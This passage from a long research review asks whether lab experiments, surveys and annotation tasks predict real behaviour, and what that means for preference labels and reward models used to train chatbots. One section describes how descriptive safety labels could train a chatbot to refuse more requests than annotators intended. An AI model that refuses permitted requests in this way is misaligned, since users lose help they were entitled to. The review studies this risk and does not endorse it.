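A study can be unrealistic even when participants' decisions have real consequences. Economists usually pay participants according to their decisions, but they still disagree about how far the results apply outside the laboratory. Much of the disagreement is about games designed to measure generosity, trust and fairness. In the dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Usually more than 60% of people give something, and the average gift is about 20% of the money, whereas few people give a fifth of their cash to strangers in the street.

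Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argue that such games can exaggerate generosity. Besides money, they name five influences on behaviour in the laboratory: moral considerations, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, the way participants select themselves into the study, and the stakes. They describe the value that a person gets from an action a as

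U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

W is the effect on the person's wealth, M is the moral cost or benefit, v is the stakes, n is the strength of social norms against the action, and s is the degree of scrutiny. When the most profitable action is also the selfish one, a watching experimenter raises s and pushes people towards generosity. Higher stakes usually make people less generous, because keeping £1,000 is more tempting than keeping £10. Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics* adds, in its account of their work, that researchers can control a game's payoffs and description but not the past experience people bring to it.

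The formula implies that scrutiny should matter little when a decision has no moral side, such as a choice between two investment funds, because the moral term M drops out. Levitt and List also accept that an artificial setting can be exactly right for testing a general theory.

Their model implies that labels can misrepresent what users would choose. Suppose a user asks whether to tell a buyer about a fault in a used car. Honesty may cost the user hundreds of pounds, but the annotator's W is the same whichever answer wins. Only M distinguishes the two answers for the annotator, and somebody may be checking the label. The model therefore predicts that the annotator will favour the honest answer more often than the user would. The label may still come closer to what users would endorse on reflection, or to what is fair to the buyer.

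List tested how scrutiny affects sports card dealers. In his experiments, buyers offered a price and sellers chose the quality of the card to supply. Dealers who knew they were in an experiment rewarded higher offers with better cards. Dealers from out of town, who had little local reputation to protect, did this much less at their own stalls, where they did not know anyone was studying them.

In *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2011), Colin Camerer replied that most experiments aim to establish how incentives, rules and information affect behaviour in general, so no particular situation outside the laboratory is the correct standard of comparison. He added that experiments don't have to involve scrutiny or low stakes. Researchers can make decisions anonymous, raise payments or recruit people other than students, and plenty of people work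 under close observation in ordinary life. He found that results usually agreed in studies that matched laboratory and field conditions closely. He also reanalysed the sports-card data and considered the evidence for a difference weak.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, compared the two settings more directly by observing the same people in both. Participants came to a London laboratory on three days of one week. On the first day, they reported how often they had done 20 kinds of good deed, such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven games for real money, including versions of the dictator game. On the third, as they left after an unrelated task, they encountered one of five situations the researchers had arranged, in which they could give money or help someone.

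Behaviour in the games did not significantly explain the help people gave or the good deeds they reported. Of the earlier studies that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez classify, seven found a link between a game and behaviour elsewhere, five found none and 14 had mixed results. They warn that journals may prefer positive findings, so the published record could overstate the link.

A single act of help is a noisy measure of generosity, though. A generous person may be late for a train, so even an excellent test of generosity would predict one encounter poorly. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also asked whether a game can identify which individuals will help, so their result doesn't settle the argument between Levitt, List and Camerer. That argument is mainly about whether average behaviour, and its response to changes in conditions, is similar inside and outside the lab.

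A reward model usually combines the labels of many annotators to learn which features of an answer people prefer, such as accuracy or warmth. It doesn't have to predict which annotator would help a stranger. A failure to predict individuals' behavior is therefore more worrying for a developer who wants to model a particular person, or tailor answers to one, than for a developer who needs a general ranking.

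### Survey answers checked against real votes

In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015), Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto tested whether surveys can identify the features that influence a real decision. Some Swiss municipalities used to decide by referendum whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. Before each vote, residents received a leaflet describing the applicants' characteristics, such as country of origin, age and education. The researchers could estimate from the results how much each characteristic had helped or hurt an applicant.

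The researchers then showed invented applicants to a representative sample of people from the same population. Some respondents read a short written description (a vignette), while others saw a table of characteristics (a conjoint design). They also varied whether applicants appeared one at a time or in pairs, and in one version they made respondents pick one of the two.

The surveys closely reproduced the pattern of real votes. The best design showed two applicants side by side in a table. On average, its estimates of how much each characteristic, such as country of origin, changed an applicant's support were within about two percentage points of those from the referendums.

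This supports the use of side-by-side comparison, the format of most preference labels. But the survey resembled the real decision unusually closely. Like the survey respondents, the Swiss voters judged strangers from a few written facts, and they voted by secret ballot with little at stake for themselves. The researchers also knew which facts the voters had received and could put the same ones in the survey, which a developer can seldom do for a chatbot user.

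### Experts in the clinic and in a study

In *The "Laboratory" Effect* (2008), David Gur and colleagues tested whether the setting affects radiologists' expert judgement. Nine experienced radiologists reread breast X-rays that they had originally read in the clinic, mixed with others that their colleagues had read there. In both settings they decided whether to recall the woman for further tests, but their decisions in the study did not affect any patient's care.

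On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the study. They also differed less from one another in the clinic, so the study exaggerated their disagreement. The study's set of cases contained a higher proportion of difficult or cancerous ones than a normal day's work, which may have changed how readily the radiologists recommended a recall. The experiment therefore can't show how much of their worse performance in the study came from the lack of consequences.

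When developers hire doctors or lawyers to label answers, the labels may therefore be less accurate than the same experts' professional advice, and measured disagreement between the experts may overstate how much they differ at work. Gur and colleagues did not test lay people, so their result does not show that experts label worse than lay people do.

### Which conditions a labelling task meets

None of these studies involved people labelling text for a language model, so applying them to annotators assumes that their findings generalise to that setting. Still, they suggest that labels are most likely to be reliable when the annotator already has a view on the question or the skill to answer it, and the task supplies the information a user would have. A programmer comparing two short functions that sort a list meets both conditions, because they know what a good function looks like and can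 run the code. They also have little reason to give a more virtuous answer because someone is watching.

Advice about a stranger's marriage meets almost none of these conditions. The annotator may never have considered the question, knows the couple only from a paragraph, and can recommend forgiveness or divorce without living with the consequences. The annotator may also want to appear kind or principled. The comparison format resembles the successful Swiss design, but deciding what to do about a marriage is unlike voting in a Swiss referendum.

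Practice alone probably won't close the gap. Annotators repeat their task hundreds of times, and so did the traders in the markets where preference reversals disappeared. But those traders saw what their choices cost them, while an annotator typically learns only whether a label matched another person's. That feedback makes annotators more consistent with one another or with the developer, but it can't show them which advice would have helped.

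Developers can change some of these conditions easily. They can let annotators say that they have no opinion, or ask how certain they are and give uncertain labels less weight, as economists do when they study what people say they would pay. They can also tell annotators more about the user's circumstances and hide the annotator's identity from whoever checks the work. They cannot give an annotator a real stake in a stranger's marriage, so for questions about such matters they need evidence from the people who asked. Some researchers combine this kind of evidence with stated preferences in a single model.

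## Experiments that change the labelling task

Evidence from payments, votes and trolley problems applies to labelling only by analogy. Some researchers have tested labelling directly. They ask people to judge the same texts but change the form, the question or the day, and check whether the labels change.

### Five versions of one form

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) compared five versions of a form for labelling hate speech and offensive language. The researchers recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to label 3,000 tweets. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then labelled up to 50 tweets using a randomly assigned version of the form. Three people labelled each tweet in each version.

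| Version of the form | Labels saying "offensive" | Labels saying "hate speech" |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

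Annotators reported the least hate speech and offensive language when the questions about both appeared on the same screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this design is the most common because it takes the fewest clicks. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, they reported less of whichever category they were asked about second, perhaps because they were tired.

The researchers then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each version, using BERT, an early language model that was popular for classifying text. They tested the classifiers on 750 new tweets, whose labels were pooled from all five versions. Each classifier's score was the average of its accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it. Scores ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language, where the one-screen classifier scored lowest, and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech.

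The classifiers did no better when the test labels came from the same version of the form as their training labels. If classifiers trained on different versions had learned different ideas of offensiveness, matching the versions should have helped. The form may mostly have changed how readily people said yes and barely affected which tweets they found worst.

But the classifiers' predictions differed. For offensive language, agreement between the one-screen classifier and the other four ranged from 0.68 to 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among the other four ranged from 0.86 to 0.90.

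### Checking for features or judging a violation

Changing the question can have a larger effect than changing the screen layout. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (*Judging facts, judging norms*, 2023) invented four sets of rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for comments in an online forum. Each set banned three features. The meal policy, for example, banned high sugar content.

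One group of participants gave descriptive labels. Without seeing the rules, they looked at a photograph or comment and said whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a participant ticked any feature. Another group, who gave normative labels, saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their verdict. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group judged every item.

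The descriptive labels implied more violations in all four settings, although both procedures should logically find the same ones. The gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than 8 for clothing and comments. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 38% of the meals, and on 63% of those that people found hardest to agree on.

Part of the gap could come from small errors adding up. Someone who wrongly ticks each absent feature 5% of the time will flag 14% of items that have none of the three features as violations. But participants reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often when they were judging whether there was a violation, so accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation.

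Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Telling the descriptive group what the judgement was for, such as whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", did not close the gap. Whether people gave their verdict before or after their reasons made no significant difference, and neither did asking about breaking the rule rather than complying with it. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone, for example by unfairly accusing them of breaking a dress code rather than just misdescribing their skirt.

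Models trained on the descriptive labels were less accurate at predicting people's verdicts and more often predicted violations where people saw none. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from randomly corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For forum comments, training a small model on normative instead of descriptive labels raised accuracy by 5.5 points, while using a larger model with descriptive labels raised it by 2.1 points. However, results in this setting varied a good deal between training runs.

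Unlike random errors in the labels, this tendency to find violations would remain however many labels a developer collected. A chatbot could become too strict in the same way. A developer might ask annotators which answers contain medical advice or violence, then train a model to refuse all requests for such answers. The model may refuse more often than the annotators would have wanted if asked directly what it should refuse.

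Balagopalan and colleagues treat the normative labels as the standard because the models were meant to reproduce human verdicts. But their participants were applying invented rules, and their labels had no consequences for any pupil. A head teacher deciding about a real pupil might be more lenient or stricter than either group.

### Rating one answer or choosing between two

Most developers train reward models on comparisons, but they could also ask people to rate answers one at a time. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had 13 crowd workers rate 1,000 answers from 1 to 7 and another 13 compare the same answers in 500 pairs. They then checked whether the answer with the higher rating had also won the comparison.

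The two formats gave different results for 59% of the pairs, but most of these disagreements were minor. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. Ties are likely on a seven-point scale when about 80% of answers score above the midpoint. The formats picked opposite winners in only 14% of all pairs, but that is a third of the pairs in which both picked a winner.

In one example, annotators who compared answers liked a dense reply and found the other one dull. Those who rated the answers separately marked the dense reply down because it was dense and didn't follow the instructions.

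Because different people did the two tasks, some mismatch would have occurred even if the format made no difference. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) avoided this problem by giving both tasks to the same 33 graduate students. The students rated single answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same answers in pairs, with "no preference" as an option. The 720 pairs came from a published Anthropic dataset.

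When the same student judged a pair once through ratings and once through a direct comparison, the two verdicts matched 60% of the time and contradicted each other 12% of the time. In the other 28%, the student had a preference in one format and none in the other. Two different students using the same format agreed nearly as often, 54% of the time for ratings and 59% for comparisons.

The format also affected which pairs caused strong disagreement, and the sets from the two formats overlapped by only about 25%. So a developer who discards such pairs to clean up a dataset will discard largely different ones depending on the format. Comparisons did not produce more agreement overall, although developers often choose them because they expect people to find them easier.

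Neither study had anyone repeat the same task in the same format. People also change their minds when the question stays the same, so the format may not have caused some of the students' contradictions.

Bansal and colleagues also looked at the effect on a trained model. They had too few human labels for this, so they used labels from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They trained one reward model on its ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers that a small language model had written to the same prompt. People compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

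When people compared answers side by side, a randomly chosen answer from the small model won 33.9% of the time, the rating-trained reward model's picks won 39.2%, and the comparison-trained reward model's picks won 45.1%. When people rated each answer separately, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 4.3 points and the rating-trained model improved it by 5 points. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons could therefore conclude that comparisons make better training data, even though a test with ratings would have shown almost no difference.

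### Judging for oneself or for someone else

A first-person label comes from the person an answer is meant for, and a third-person label comes from someone judging on that person's behalf. Nearly all paid annotation produces third-person labels, but there is little direct evidence on how the two kinds differ.

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) tested how well crowd workers can guess a stranger's opinions. The workers read a profile of someone who had answered a Pew Research Center survey and guessed which of two answers that person had given. The majority view of three workers was right in 190 of 300 cases (63%), while random guessing would be right half the time. Even when the workers were confident, they were right in only 30 of 42 cases.

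The profiles may have lacked the relevant facts. Dong and colleagues point out that you can't infer much about what someone likes to drink from knowing they are a doctor. The respondents' inconsistency may also have limited the score. If 70% of their answers were coin flips, as Converse's figures suggested for his questions, even a guesser who got all the other answers right would score only 65% overall. The result may not apply to people judging a chatbot's replies, because it came from survey answers.

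*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment closer to chatbot use. The 87 participants took questions from their own ChatGPT histories and compared two new answers to each. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to personal details about the participant and one without. When the model was told to use the details where relevant, participants preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the other 41.9%. When it was encouraged to personalise as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

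The researchers also had AI systems judge the answers as outsiders, given the same personal details. These judges chose the personalised answer substantially more often than the participants did. An outsider may count it as a merit that an answer mentions the user's job, but the user knows whether they wanted it mentioned. Human annotators might make the same mistake, although the study didn't test them.

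### Whether a label records a preference at all

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have no preference to report, like many of Converse's survey respondents. They sort labels into four categories and want developers to check whether annotators have a preference before deciding how to combine their labels. Their examples come from people who gave the same reply different scores out of 100.

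- **Non-attitudes** have no preference behind them. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude such labels or give them less weight.
- **Constructed preferences** depend on what the annotator happens to notice. Someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. The remedy is a better question.
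- **Measurement artifacts** arise when the task goes wrong. An annotator gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's question, and had probably not read it properly the first time. Here the developer should fix the form or screen the annotators.
- **Genuine preferences** reflect real views, though these may not be fully settled. One person gave 63 and 85 to a reply that agreed with a political statement about insurrection. These labels are suitable for training.

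Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks to tell the categories apart. Different answers to the same question at different times suggest a non-attitude, and different answers to equivalent wordings suggest a constructed preference. If answers depend on the order of the items, the annotator may be taking shortcuts. If answers to related questions are inconsistent, the annotator may have no coherent position.

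None of these checks would catch annotators who each interpret an instruction consistently but differently from one another. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can pass every check. Finding these differences requires interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

A basic version of the checks is cheap. In the paper's example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling job.

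### What the inconsistencies in two datasets mean

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries held live conversations with 21 language models. They scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. In the second, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were.

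In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had responded to very similar prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs, or 20%. In PluriHarms, with a looser definition of similarity, the figure was 240 of 673, or 36%.

But similar prompts can have different replies. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, but the replies were also identical in only 65. PRISM participants scored up to four models' replies to each opening prompt, so some of these "inconsistencies" may be preferences for one reply over another. An appendix that uses the same thresholds reports 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent, and there is no clear explanation for the large difference between the two counts.

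For a stricter test, the researchers kept only the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, reply and model were the same. They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. Because these pairs were chosen for their differing scores, the 57% doesn't apply to all labels. The paper doesn't report how many identical repeats received similar scores, so the 44 pairs can't show how common the problem is.

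The classification also relied on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classed all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but that result partly follows from the definition. Other factors could explain why the same greeting scored 10, 50 and 100. The matching didn't account for the other replies on the screen, and a plain hello may look poor beside a livelier one. Kirk and colleagues also warn that the slider adds noise to each person's scores.

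Carelessness may also explain the inconsistencies, though Ghafouri and colleagues reply that they persist among annotators who pass attention checks. Carelessness also matters for training in its own right. *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) found that models generalised less well from test questions whose writers had taken shortcuts.

The PluriHarms data include three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered the same request in different words. Annotators' scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. A gap that wide is hard to attribute to a real difference between the requests, but there were only three such pairs, and a single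 researcher decided that they were equivalent.

The paper's most striking result is that dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency. PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator

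inconsistency = variance of the annotator's scores within a theme / variance expected in random sets of the same annotator's scores

Suppose five prompts about privacy range from mild to severe. One annotator scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while another scores them all between 85 and 95. If random sets of either annotator's scores have a variance of 1,000, the first annotator has an inconsistency of about 0.8 and the second has one close to zero. Yet the first might give the same five scores next week. The formula can therefore rate people as inconsistent because they distinguish mild cases from severe ones.

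This may help explain why the more "consistent" half of the annotators scored prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about half that gap, although the abstract describes 13 points as the effect of filtering.

Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote. The verdict reversed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators instead of from everyone, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Some borderline verdicts would probably change with any smaller pool, but the paper doesn't report how many reversed with a random half.

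The result shows that the choice of annotators can change a safety label when each prompt gets only five votes, but not that the stricter verdicts are more accurate or that a model trained on them would behave better. Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model, and they describe the effect on one as an open question. They also found that annotators' age, politics, education and other recorded traits barely predicted their inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid inconsistent annotators by selecting on those traits.

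### Asking the same person again

The simplest test of consistency is to repeat the question. In the experiment with ChatGPT histories, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before in 51 cases (68%). They did so 74% of the time when they had originally called that answer "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

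With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The other 24 cases may not all be reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same".

Two different accounts fit a repeat rate of 68%. Participants might lean towards one answer in every pair and choose it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or they might have fixed views on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. Every label is informative under the first account, but nearly two thirds carry no information under the second. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the accounts, because both predict the same answer all three times for 52% of pairs.

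Because slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers kept only 291 pairs with clear preferences, out of 821 usable judgements. Their reward model predicted the participant's choice for 72.8% of these pairs. The best accuracy a model could reach depends on why people's choices vary. If people have fixed views on some pairs and choose at random on the others, a repeat rate of 74% limits any model to about 74% accuracy, so this one is close to the limit. If people lean one way on every pair, a perfect model could reach about 85%.

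Keeping only strong preferences gives cleaner data but removes the close comparisons, which are the most vulnerable to bias from the artificial setting. Asking annotators the same question twice doesn't reveal this bias, because an annotator who always picks the longer answer will be consistent.

### Which version matches real use

Kern et al. and Balagopalan et al. assigned people to tasks at random, so their results are good evidence that the task itself changes the labels. But none of the studies compared the labels with what people did or gained when they used a finished product. The percentages in Kern's table don't show which form is best, because the true share of offensive tweets is unknown.

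A developer could choose the version of the labelling task that most resembles how people use the product. A chatbot user normally sees one reply, which is a reason to collect single ratings, although users don't score replies from 1 to 7 either. A forum moderator decides whether a comment breaks the rules, so annotators could be asked the same question. These are reasonable guesses, but the task may still lack the features of real use that matter most, such as having a stake in the result.

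In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the two test formats gave different results for how much the training format mattered, and there was no reason to trust one over the other. Another batch of labels can't resolve this. A more informative experiment would have the same people label answers in several formats and later use a chatbot for their own questions. Researchers could then see which format best predicted the replies people acted on, or the ones that helped them. The study of participants with ChatGPT histories came closest to this, since the questions were their own. But the participants were paid to revisit old questions, and the researchers recorded which answers they preferred, not which ones helped.

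## Models trained on survey answers and laboratory choices

Some researchers train a model to predict how people answer questionnaires or what they choose in psychology experiments, without asking anyone to judge a chatbot's replies. Such a model can stand in for participants when a real survey would be slow or expensive. A developer could also use one to estimate what different groups of users would think of a new rule.

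Asking an ordinary chatbot to answer a survey as, say, a conservative Texan gives rough results that tend towards caricature. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports for the Pew Research Center that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that Americans' political leanings explain only about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' simulated answers. More capable models stereotyped people at least as much as a small one did. These results apply only to prompting, and training models on real answers is an attempt to improve on them.

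### How a poll becomes a training signal

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called SubPOP from American opinion polls. One example question asks how likely it is these days that a woman will miss out on a job or promotion that goes to an equally or less qualified man.

1. The prompt describes a group, such as people who live in the South, and gives the question with lettered options from "very likely" to "very unlikely", plus "refused".
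2. The model assigns a probability to each letter.
3. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the shares of the group who chose each option in the poll, and computes a penalty for the mismatch.
4. It adjusts the model to lower the average penalty across all questions and groups.

If h is the share of the group that chose an option and m is the model's probability for it, the penalty is

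the sum over all options of h × log(h / m)

Suppose 20% of Southerners said "very likely" and 50% said "somewhat likely", while the model gives these options 40% and 30% and matches the group on the other options. The penalty is 0.2 × log(0.5) + 0.5 × log(1.67), or about 0.12. Each adjustment changes an option's score in proportion to the group's share minus the model's probability, so "somewhat likely" rises and "very likely" falls. The penalty reaches zero only when every probability equals the group's share.

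RLHF can train a model to give an answer almost every time when 62% of annotators prefer it. Under Suh and colleagues' method, an answer chosen by 62% of poll respondents should get a probability of 62% from the model, so training copies any bias caused by the poll's setting but doesn't amplify it.

SubPOP's training set has 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with answers from 22 groups defined by traits such as region, education and ideology. The training set and a smaller test set together contain about 70,000 group-question pairs. Suh and colleagues tested the trained models on about 500 questions from other Pew surveys and 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. They measured error by how much probability would have to move between options, and how far along the scale, for the predictions to match the real answers. Predicting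 "very unlikely" when most people said "somewhat likely" therefore counts as a larger error than predicting "very likely".

| Source of the predicted answers | Error on unseen Pew questions | Error on General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B with the best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B after training on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
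| A fresh sample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row shows the error that chance alone produces when pollsters sample people, so no model can be expected to do much better. Training closed about 41% of the gap between the best prompt's error and that limit on the Pew questions, and about half of it on the General Social Survey.

The gains also extended to groups missing from the training data. None of the 22 training groups was defined by age, but training a smaller model still closed about 45% of the gap for age groups, nearly as much as for the groups it had trained on. Before training, changing the education level named in the prompt did not shift the model's answers in the way that real groups' answers differ. After training, the shifts resembled the differences between real groups.

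Training on more polls would reduce the error only slowly, since a quarter of the data produced roughly three quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce one model's error to 0.07, which is still more than twice the limit.

Other researchers train models on individual answers instead of group shares. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and found that this improved simulations of studies that were not in the training data.

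### Centaur and the psychology laboratory

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), whose paper later appeared in *Nature*, rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, covering 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people who gambled on slot machines with unknown odds, memorised items or learned to sort objects into categories. Each transcript contains the instructions and everything one participant saw and did, in order. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict each choice from the text before it. They ignored its errors on all other words so that it learned to predict people's choices rather than the instructions. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

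Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. On average, Centaur gave a 64% probability to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the published scores.) Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat them when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third slot machine to a task that had two.

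The comparison somewhat favours Centaur, because the specialised models used one set of parameter values for everyone, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each individual. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) raises this point, but its main criticism is that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like a person.

Someone might pick the left-hand slot machine 50 times, notice that it has stopped paying, and then pick the right-hand one 50 times. The rule "same as last time" would correctly predict 98 of the last 99 choices. But if the rule were used to generate all the choices, it would never produce a switch.

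Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play such a game alone by feeding its choices back into the prompt. The better machine paid out 80% of the time for 50 rounds and 20% after that. In some runs, Centaur kept choosing it to the end. The original Llama predicted choices in this game less accurately but adapted more as expected when it played. The reference data for this game came from a simple learning formula, not from people. In a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, Centaur made substantially more errors than human participants do.

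The two teams disagree on a third task. People explore unfamiliar slot machines more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur explored similarly to people when it played alone, while Namazova and colleagues found that it missed the effect of the number of choices left. One team estimated how much a player values new information and the other counted how often a player picks the better machine, which may explain some of the disagreement.

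The distinction matters to a developer who wants simulated users for practice conversations, because the model has to produce everything the user says without a real person's earlier choices to guide it.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) test whether the model uses the instructions at all. For the four tasks on which Centaur had performed best, they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the sequence of past choices, Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices.

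The false instruction is a debatable test, because the transcript that follows it shows a person who isn't always choosing J, and a good predictor should go by what that person does. Centaur also performed significantly better with the real instructions than without them, so it used them to some extent. But the deletions show that a model can score well on a laboratory task with little information about what the task is. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model would predict the same person's choices in a different situation.

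Centaur can be useful despite these faults. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed psychological theories using experiments that each had 25 participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers then checked the theories against ten experiments with real people and found that theories built this way can generalise to humans, though all ten experiments were laboratory tasks.

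### Predictions checked against behaviour

A model that accurately predicts answers to unseen survey questions has learned how people answer surveys, but this is weak evidence of how they behave outside surveys. The training and test answers come from the same kind of setting and contain the same bias from that setting, so the test cannot detect the bias even if it is very large.

Suppose 70% of people tell a pollster that they would pay extra for green electricity, but only 40% do so when offered it. A model that predicts 70% matches the poll exactly but overestimates purchases by 30 percentage points. Economists' work on hypothetical bias suggests that such overestimates are common.

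No published study appears to have compared the predictions of a SubPOP model or Centaur with what people did outside surveys and laboratories. Researchers could do this with data from the Swiss study of citizenship votes, for example, which has survey answers and referendum results for the same kind of decision. They could train a model on the survey answers and test whether it predicts the votes.

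The closest evidence comes from models that researchers prompted without first training them on survey answers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. They compared the simulated groups to predict the effect of each treatment, such as reading a particular message. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. In an expanded version, the correlations were lower for 15 megastudies, very large experiments that test many treatments, some of them on real behaviour. The model also overestimated the size of effects. A developer could use such predictions to choose which of several messages to test, but not to estimate how much the best one would achieve.

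Recent models can also forecast the size of effects. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked them to predict the results. She used only studies whose findings came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, half of the forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. The model's average squared error was 39% lower than that of a forecast based on the average effect in the other papers.

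Vivalt asked the model for a forecast, as one might ask an economist, rather than having it play a participant. A model can learn from its training text that people overstate what they will pay, and correct for it. Training on survey answers could weaken that correction by rewarding the model for repeating what people say, but nobody has tested this.

In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared language models with decision models, a new class of AI that returns probabilities over a fixed set of options. They used a household spending survey, economic games and a field experiment in the labour market. The best decision models reproduced the variety of human responses more closely than language models did in all three settings, but were worse at identifying the most common response in the games.

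Some evidence links survey answers to behaviour at the level of groups. *ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared Pew surveys with data on who saw 1.5 million advertisements on Meta's platforms. Regions with similar advertising audiences tended to have similar opinions (a correlation of 0.87), as did groups defined by age and gender (0.65).

These figures measure which groups resemble each other. If everyone overstated their generosity by the same amount, the groups would keep their order and the correlation would stay high, but every prediction of actual giving would be wrong. The advertising data are also an imperfect record of behaviour because advertisers choose whom to target. Bhattacharyya and colleagues adjusted for the size of each group, but this doesn't remove the effect of targeting. They also trained models on the same data, which is a form of training on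 recorded behaviour.

### Format effects when models answer surveys

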